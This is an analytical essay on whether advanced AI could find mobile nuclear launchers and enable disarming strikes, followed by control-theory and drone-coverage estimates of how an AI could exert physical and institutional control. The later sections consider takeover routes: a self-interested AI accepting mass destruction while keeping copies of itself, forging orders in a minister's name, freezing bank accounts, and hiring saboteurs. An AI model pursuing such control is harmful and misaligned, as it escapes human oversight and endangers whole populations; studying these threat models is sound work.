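Some historical evidence supports expecting mistakes. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how American strategists of the 1950s wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union had planned its bomber bases with secrecy and protection in mind. American intelligence services had already located many Soviet military sites, partly by questioning more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union. The Soviet bombers needed six to eight hours just to load, and Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who knew this, called them "sitting ducks" in 1960.

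The Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, the SS-25, in 1985, and President Reagan's government urgently ordered a programme to target such weapons. The launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a supply vehicle with a field kitchen, and any of them might use a radio. Satellites that received the same transmission could locate its source to within a few kilometres. If the Americans could also decode the messages, they could learn over months which code names meant which launch sites. Pictures of the region also helped narrow the search, because the missile weighed more than 100 tons and only some roads could support it.

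How well this worked is still largely secret. Censors have blacked out the two pages on the subject in an official history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that intercepted radio signals had revealed the positions of SS-24 missiles, which were carried on trains. The Americans also planned a stealth drone to watch launchers continuously, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended. Long and Green conclude that the search had at least some success, and this evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

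According to the same official history, the programme had to make it possible to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the mobile force. Even at 75 percent, 25 of 100 launchers would survive. The target for the most ambitious known search for mobile missiles was therefore well short of exhaustive surveillance.

Long and Green consider the Gulf War of 1991, which sceptics usually cite, a poor guide to a nuclear war. American aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and nobody could confirm the destruction of a single launcher. But the Americans had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, and they attacked with aircraft and conventional bombs, which leave much less room for error than fast nuclear missiles. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, and pilots took few risks to hunt a weapon that could not reach the United States. American forces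 have since acquired stealth drones, ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks, and a system that combines intercepted signals from the ground, the air and space in real time.

Iraq's crews had also stayed off the radio and used landlines and couriers. A nuclear state could do the same, but Long and Green point out that its orders would arrive slowly and its launchers would have to stay near cables or meeting places. Iran's leader apparently accepted a similar loss of control in 2026 to stay hidden. Slow orders may be good enough for a state that only wants to be sure of retaliating eventually.

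### How many chains lead to a launcher

Lieber and Press wrote that hiding was becoming harder than ever, though they also called finding mobile forces "a major challenge". They expected the strongest countries to keep their arsenals safe and weaker ones with few weapons to struggle. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* is more pessimistic about one strong country, China. It cites recent attacks on strategic forces and argues that China's nuclear force, which still relies heavily on mobile launchers, is significantly less survivable than policymakers might expect.

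Much of the disagreement with MacDonald is about how many kinds of evidence the searcher can use. Long and Green complained that Li examined only radar satellites and left out radio interception, ground sensors and drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* adds hacked computers, security cameras, phones and informants. It predicts that the breakthrough will come from AI that directs and combines many sensors, rather than from any single sensor.

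Combining several kinds of evidence could work if they were independent. If three independent kinds each revealed 90 percent of the launchers, together they would reveal 99.9 percent, which is enough for a 90 percent chance of finding all 100. But the kinds of evidence may not be independent, because a well-trained crew that moves only when no satellite is overhead is also likely to leave its phones behind and keep its radio off. Launchers missing from one kind of evidence would then tend to be missing from the others, and all three would mostly reveal the same careless crews.

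### Decoys and disguise

A defender can also deploy decoys. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys. An attacker who cannot tell them apart has to strike all 1,000. With an AI that sorted them with 99 percent accuracy, the attacker would strike about 99 launchers and 9 decoys, which would save nearly nine-tenths of the warheads but still miss one launcher on average.

The AI may have trouble reaching 99 percent. Fetter and Sankaran note that countries may never rehearse their full set of countermeasures in peacetime. A program trained on peacetime pictures would see some of these countermeasures for the first time in the hours before a nuclear war, with no chance to learn from its errors. A superintelligence might anticipate many of them, but its owners could not check beforehand whether it had anticipated them all.

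AI can also help with deception. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that AI could generate false radio traffic that is hard to distinguish from real traffic, and that a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute report describes using AI to fake images, voices and intercepted messages to mislead a rival about where a missile force is and how ready it is. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that AI may turn out to be a "fog of war machine". That would make disarming strikes less reliable.

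Geist's argument is strongest when the two sides have similar AI. If the attacker's AI is much better, it might detect flaws in fakes where the defender's AI could find none. But if a launcher is hidden in one of a row of identical closed sheds, there is no such flaw to detect.

### Forecasts for a world with advanced AI

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, both associated with the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, discussed the question in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in November 2025. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive, but they consider finding launchers a good problem for AI because states have many pictures of them, some from military parades, and collect far more data than analysts can study. Winter-Levy said AI could shrink the areas to search and to bombard by orders of magnitude. But a defender could respond with netting over roads, decoys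 or faster driving, none of which requires advanced AI.

Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher, is much less reassured. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that an attacker might not have to track launchers at all. Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons at known locations in peacetime, and finding them becomes critical only if an alarmed defender sends them out. Missile defence could then intercept whatever missiles survived the first strike.

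Missile defence can greatly improve the attacker's odds. Suppose the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers and a 90 percent chance of shooting down each surviving missile. The chance that no missile gets through is about 90 percent, compared with 37 percent without the defence. The same defence would do much worse against a submarine. Winter-Levy put the number of warheads on a single submarine at up to 200, and if the defence stopped 90 percent of those, 20 would still get through.

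The United States does not have such a defence. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, and envisages about 100,000 more in space. At the Congressional Budget Office's price of $22 million each, those would cost $2.2 trillion. If AI cut the price tenfold, as he roughly expects by the mid-2030s, they would cost $220 billion, not counting replacements.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between these two. It gives a low probability to a disarming strike succeeding only by finding and destroying weapons, partly because camouflage and decoys are cheap. It considers a strike combined with missile defence more plausible. It argues that deterrence mainly gives a state time to develop its own AI and better ways of protecting its weapons. China could probably do this. Russia has a huge arsenal but hardly any AI industry, so it might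 slowly become obsolete without ever being attacked. Small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

### Speed

Winter-Levy compared how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster than they can adapt, dangerous periods follow. He expects armed forces to need a long time to test a new system and rewrite their plans around it, even if the technology arrives suddenly.

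Pimpale expects the side with better AI to keep pulling ahead, because it can answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can invent the next. He estimates that an attacker would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. His AI Frontiers article bases this on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other spends to neutralise it. A defence that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile loses the race, but it would win if AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000. He gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to measure their orientation. They can cost over $100,000, though their parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for design and testing, and AI could do much of that work.

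This is plausible for spacecraft but less so for launchers. A shed, a net or a wooden decoy is already cheap and involves little engineering that AI could make cheaper. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that the defender can also build these within months, while even the US government's optimistic estimate for its Golden Dome missile defence was three years. If the contest were only about launchers, a defender that noticed the danger could probably keep up.

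### Warning

Whether the defender would notice depends on how the attacker gains its advantage. A new satellite constellation would be easy to notice, but Winter-Levy conceded that better analysis might be nearly invisible. If a state used AI to learn more from the images and signals it already collects, its rivals might not learn that their launchers had become easier to find, and would have no reason to change how they operate them.

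An attack on launchers in their garrisons also depends on surprise. According to Pimpale, missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess the situation and order a response. The launchers would still be in their garages when the missiles hit. A state could reduce this danger by always keeping some launchers hidden in the countryside. If 10 of 100 were out at any time, a perfect strike on the garrisons would leave those 10. This would use more fuel, wear out vehicles faster, and raise the risk of accidents with nuclear weapons on public roads.

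The alternative is to wait for a crisis and then disperse every launcher. The Foreign Policy Research Institute report notes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and warns that doing so could provoke the attack it was meant to guard against. Fetter and Sankaran worry that even satellites that cannot track launchers continuously may detect preparations to move them, and that a rival that believed war was coming could be tempted to strike first. Moderately good surveillance may therefore be dangerous long before anyone can find every launcher.

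### The certainty an attacker needs

Lalwani asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI knew, with 100 percent certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and to consider whether he would believe it. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, so the president would have to trust a system that had never done the job. A superintelligence could be correct about all 100 launchers and still have no way to prove it to him unless he already trusted its judgement.

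The certainty an attacker needs depends on what it is willing to lose. According to the summary published with the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), the 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal that survived a 95 percent effective strike could still do vast damage. Most academics who study deterrence would agree that such a strike is pointless, but supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. With the 99 percent figure used earlier, there is a 37 percent chance that no launcher survives, a 37 percent chance that exactly one does, and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. Supporters of damage limitation might call a strike with those odds a success, even though most deterrence academics would call it a failure.

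Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to accept losses. One reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* extended this to an AI acting for itself, which might accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because it could keep copies in many places and restore them after the war. The essay's author agreed that attackers who can rebuild easily, or who care mainly about the distant future, would need a much smaller advantage before they struck. Such attackers would not need to find every launcher.

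## From seeing to controlling

An attacker who knows where every launcher is still has to hit the launchers before they move. Milder kinds of control have similar requirements. To stop a smuggler's truck, a government needs a way to send an order, someone or something near the road to carry it out, and enough speed to catch the truck. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* divides attacks on hidden forces among finders, controllers who choose the targets, and the weapons that strike them. A superintelligence could replace the controllers and get more out of the finders' sensors, but it would still need weapons to strike the targets.

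### Enough different responses

In 1956, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses a controller needs. He used the word "variety" for the number of distinct states something can be in. His law of requisite variety covers situations where each disturbance would lead to a different outcome if the controller always responded in the same way. In such situations:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

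A room might drift through 12 temperatures, one degree apart, if nobody touched the heater. The heater has four settings, each three degrees warmer than the last. Someone who always picks the best setting can limit the room to three temperatures, and a better thermometer would not reduce that number. Holding the room at a single temperature would take 12 settings. The disturbances have a variety of 3.6 bits and the heater can remove 2, which leaves 1.6.

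A police force with perfect cameras could distinguish a burst pipe, a heart attack and a riot, but it would handle most of them badly if it could only send a patrol car. A very capable AI would choose better among the available responses and might invent new ones, though many of those would need equipment or trained people.

A controller needs fewer responses if one of them works against many disturbances. A locked gate stops many different intruders. A curfew lets the police treat everyone outdoors at night the same way, without working out what each person is doing. Such measures take little effort, but they give only crude control, since a government that keeps everybody at home cannot also have them at work.

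### How fast uncertainty grows

In an unstable system, such as a broom balanced on a hand, small deviations grow unless something corrects them. In 2004, two pairs of engineers, Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, published results on how much information such corrections require. If each independent deviation grows by a factor *a* every second, the data-rate theorem states that steadying the system takes:

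bits per second > log2(a₁) + log2(a₂) + …

The sum includes only deviations that grow. In other words, the channel has to carry information faster than the system generates uncertainty. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with a general version of this result for systems without noise, and Nair and Evans with one for noisy systems.

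Consider a drone whose distance from its course doubles every second if nothing corrects it. The controller knows the drone's position to within a range 1 m wide. A second later, the range is 2 m wide. From a one-bit message, the controller can learn which half of the range the drone is in, narrowing the range back to 1 m. The table shows what happens at other data rates.

| Bits per second | Change in the range each second | Width after 20 seconds |
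|---|---|---|
| 0 | doubles | about 1,050 km |
| 0.5 | grows by 41% | about 1 km |
| 1 | stays the same | 1 m |
| 2 | halves | about a thousandth of a millimetre |

In practice, exactly one bit a second is too little. If gusts of wind add 10 cm of uncertainty every second, the range keeps growing by 5 cm a second at one bit. At two bits, it settles at 5 cm.

The drone also needs motors strong enough to make the corrections. If they can move it at most 1 m towards its course each second, a drone that is 2 m off course will be 3 m off after one second and 5 m off after two, even with perfect information. The link's reliability matters too. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, by Sahai and Mitter, deals with noisy links, where a high average data rate may not be enough because the deviation keeps growing while the controller waits for a message it can trust.

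The theorem's minimum is small. If each of the world's 8.2 billion people had one unstable quantity that doubled every second, the messages needed to steady them all would total a little over 8.2 gigabits a second. That is about 4 percent of the capacity of the laser link on NASA's TBIRD satellite. People are far more complicated than this, and the sensors would already have to be measuring the right quantity, so the real figure would be much higher. Even so, sending the messages would probably be easier than supplying 8.2 billion devices that could act on them.

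### Fast signals and slow vehicles

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal can reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 km away, in about 0.1 seconds. Detours and switching equipment add a little delay. A truck at 60 km an hour moves 1.7 m in 0.1 seconds. If a patrol car then takes ten minutes to arrive, the truck moves 10 km.

Signal delay matters for very fast tasks. The tilt of a pencil balanced on its point doubles in about 0.07 seconds, so it would grow about sevenfold during a signal's round trip to the far side of the Earth. Drones avoid this by steadying themselves with an onboard chip, so a distant AI would only have to tell them where to go.

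As with ground sensors, the number of drone stations needed to reach any point in a territory is the territory's area divided by the area within one station's reach, plus 21 percent for overlap. A station's reach is the distance a drone can fly before the deadline. The table uses an area of 75,000 square kilometres, about the size of the desert in western Iraq. In the first row, the drone flies at 120 km an hour and has to arrive within ten minutes of a detection, including one minute to decide and launch. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

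| Case | Reach | Stations |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km an hour, ten minutes | 18 km | 89 |
| No time lost on deciding and launching | 20 km | 72 |
| 240 km an hour | 36 km | 22 |
| Five minutes to arrive | 8 km | 451 |

If the AI decided instantly and the drone took off at once, about a fifth fewer stations would be needed. Doubling the drone's speed would cut the number by three-quarters, but air resistance is about four times as strong at twice the speed, so each kilometre would take about four times as much energy. The distances are realistic for existing drones. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) report in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* that early versions of the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target, had a range of up to 40 km and could fly for 40 minutes.

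Covering all the land on Earth in the same way would take about 177,000 stations. But a station with one drone can answer only one call at a time. If a drone spends nine minutes flying each way and 12 minutes at the scene, each call occupies it for half an hour. With one alarm per person per month, the world would have about 11 million alarms an hour and need 5.6 million drones in use at once, plus others recharging. Ukraine alone makes millions of small drones a year, so industry could supply them even without the explosive growth that some forecasters expect.

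These drones could film people, broadcast orders through a loudspeaker or explode, but they could not search a house or take someone to prison. Heavier machines could do more, though a hovering drone needs 2.8 times as much power to lift twice the weight with the same rotors.

### Hunting Scuds in 1991

In January 1991, an American-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq responded by firing Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain from mobile launchers. The coalition controlled the air, and its satellites detected the launches by their heat. Soldiers in the desert could see the fireball from nearly 50 km away. But the coalition could seldom hit a launcher before it drove off.

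| The hunt in numbers | |
|---|---|
| Missiles Iraq fired | 88 |
| Coalition flights against Scud targets | 2,493 |
| Times patrolling strike aircraft sighted a mobile launcher | 42 |
| Times they could aim well enough to release weapons | 8 |
| Mobile launchers that coalition aircraft reported hitting | about 100 |
| Confirmed destroyed from the air | 0 |

The number of flights comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. It is higher than Long and Green's figure of about 1,500, probably because it includes attacks on factories and fixed launch sites. According to the US Department of Defense, most and possibly all of the 100 reported launchers were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scuds on the sensors. Time reported that commanders had announced the destruction of 16 mobile launchers during the war. Iraq said it had lost none, and UN inspectors had no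 evidence to disprove this, though some launchers may have been destroyed without leaving proof.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* notes that a launcher could be 8 km from its launch site within ten minutes, anywhere in an area of about 200 square kilometres. When British commandos found a target, bombs took at least 50 minutes to arrive, by which time a launcher moving at the same speed could be anywhere within 5,000 square kilometres. Attacking before the launch was no easier. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire such a missile, but the Iraqis had cut this to less than half an hour. They hid in gullies and under bridges, and their launchers looked almost the same as ordinary trucks on radar and heat cameras.

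A capable AI might have recognised more of the decoys and predicted some of the hiding places. It could also have passed on the commandos' reports immediately, but the aircraft would still have needed time to arrive.

### From 20 minutes to four

Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, intercepted radio signals and satellite images, and sends targets to drone crews. It has cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from about 20 minutes to 3–5 minutes, according to a New York Times report summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*. The table shows how far a vehicle moving as fast as an Iraqi launcher could get in each case.

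| Delay | Distance | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes (Iraq, 1991) | 40 km | 5,000 km² |
| 20 minutes (Ukraine, before Delta) | 16 km | 800 km² |
| 3 to 5 minutes (Ukraine, 2026) | 2.4 to 4 km | 18 to 50 km² |

Better software accounts for part of the improvement. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *What is the kill chain* that its AI identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment in real time and can save analysts up to 90 percent of the time they spend searching images. The ministry does not explain how it measured these figures. The rest of the improvement comes from having thousands of drones in the air around the clock, so that one is often already close to the target.

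Russia has improved too. Some Ukrainian soldiers recalled that in 2022 Russian artillery took nearly three hours to fire on them after detecting them, though other units came under fire within minutes. Russia later paired the Lancet with a second drone that can stay up for four hours, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans. The second drone keeps the target in view until the Lancet arrives, so the area to search doesn't grow.

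This kind of control takes an enormous number of machines for the area covered. ISW, an American think tank that maps the war in Ukraine, describes in *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* a "kill zone" reaching 15 to 25 km from the front line, in which drones threaten anyone who moves. If the front is 1,200 km long and the zone extends 20 km on each side, it covers 48,000 square kilometres, or about 0.03 percent of the world's land. If 5,000 drones are enough to patrol it, patrolling all the world's land at the same density would take about 15 million, and the owner would have to keep replacing them.

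Many targets survive even inside the zone. Ukrainian gunners keep their guns in covered shelters and move them to separate netted positions to fire. According to a source that Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite, small attack drones steered by video hit their targets on only 43 percent of missions, and jamming stopped 31 percent. If each attempt is independent, an attacker needs six drones for a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, and a hit may not destroy the target.

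The drones are also much better at preventing things than at making them happen. They can stop soldiers from crossing a field, for example, but cannot run the village on the other side. They have forced both armies to spread out, and ISW writes that neither side has been able to carry out large-scale manoeuvres since late 2023.

Armies still find it hard to work out what they have destroyed. In June 2026, after months of war, AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left* reported the president's estimate. In November, Ynet cited a Wall Street Journal report that the United States believed Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its pre-war stock. Error may not explain the whole difference, because Iran may have built some of these missiles in the meantime. An Israeli official warned that it was rearming.

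### Control without force

These calculations assume that the controller has to send a machine to every target, but governments seldom work that way. Most countries have only a few police officers per thousand people, and they manage because nearly everyone obeys most laws without an officer present. If a shoplifter would gain $50 from a theft and expects to pay $1,000 if caught, the theft stops being worthwhile once he thinks the chance of getting caught is above 5 percent. His decision depends on how likely he thinks he is to be caught, so a few visible cameras and well-publicised arrests might be enough to deter him.

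People also change lawful behaviour when they think someone may be watching. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, that revealed mass internet surveillance by the United States. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had risen to about 3 million a month just before the revelations. Within two months they fell to about 2.2 million, a drop of 27 percent, and they had not recovered a year later.

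Penney could not observe why any individual stopped reading. Part of the drop may have been a return to normal, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably increased interest in terrorism. But readership stayed low for a long time, and articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop. If fear of surveillance caused most of the drop, news reports alone changed what many people read, without anyone contacting or punishing them. The effect was limited, however, since almost three-quarters of the views continued.

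Cameras in public places have a smaller effect on crime. Eric Piza and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13 percent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The cameras worked best in car parks and had no significant effect on violent crime, perhaps because people who are angry or drunk seldom think about cameras.

A controller can also act through systems that people already depend on. In February 2022, the Canadian government used emergency powers against protesters who were blocking streets in Ottawa, and banks froze more than 200 accounts without anyone having to visit the account holders' homes. An AI that controlled a bank's computers could freeze the accounts of millions of people within seconds. It could use connected cars and electronic locks in a similar way. The people affected could respond by using cash,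 disconnecting the devices or persuading the bank to reverse the decision.

Institutions give a controller many of the varied responses that Ashby's law requires. A minister who orders the police to close a port does not have to plan how to handle each ship, because thousands of officers work out the details. An AI that advised the minister, or sent convincing orders in the minister's name, could get the same work done without building robots.

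An AI could also hire people. In March 2024, men acting for Dylan Earl, a British man whom Russia's Wagner mercenary group had recruited over the messaging app Telegram, set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Wagner's recruiters did not have to enter Britain, and an AI with money could recruit people in the same way. But police caught Earl, and a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. An AI that worked through hired people would have to replace them after each arrest, and some of them would talk to the police.

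The strongest reason to doubt that a shortage of machines would hold back a superintelligence is that it could start by using existing people and organisations, and it might be much better than any human leader at persuading and coordinating them. Its control would still depend on their cooperation. Officials can ignore good advice, as Israeli officers did before the attack across the Gaza barrier, and they may refuse an order once they learn that it came from an AI.

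Fear also works less well on people who have decided to fight. Iraq's missile crews knew aircraft were hunting them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon credited the air campaign with cutting their launches from five a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day afterwards. But the crews kept firing, and launched more missiles in the last week of the war than in the weeks just before it.
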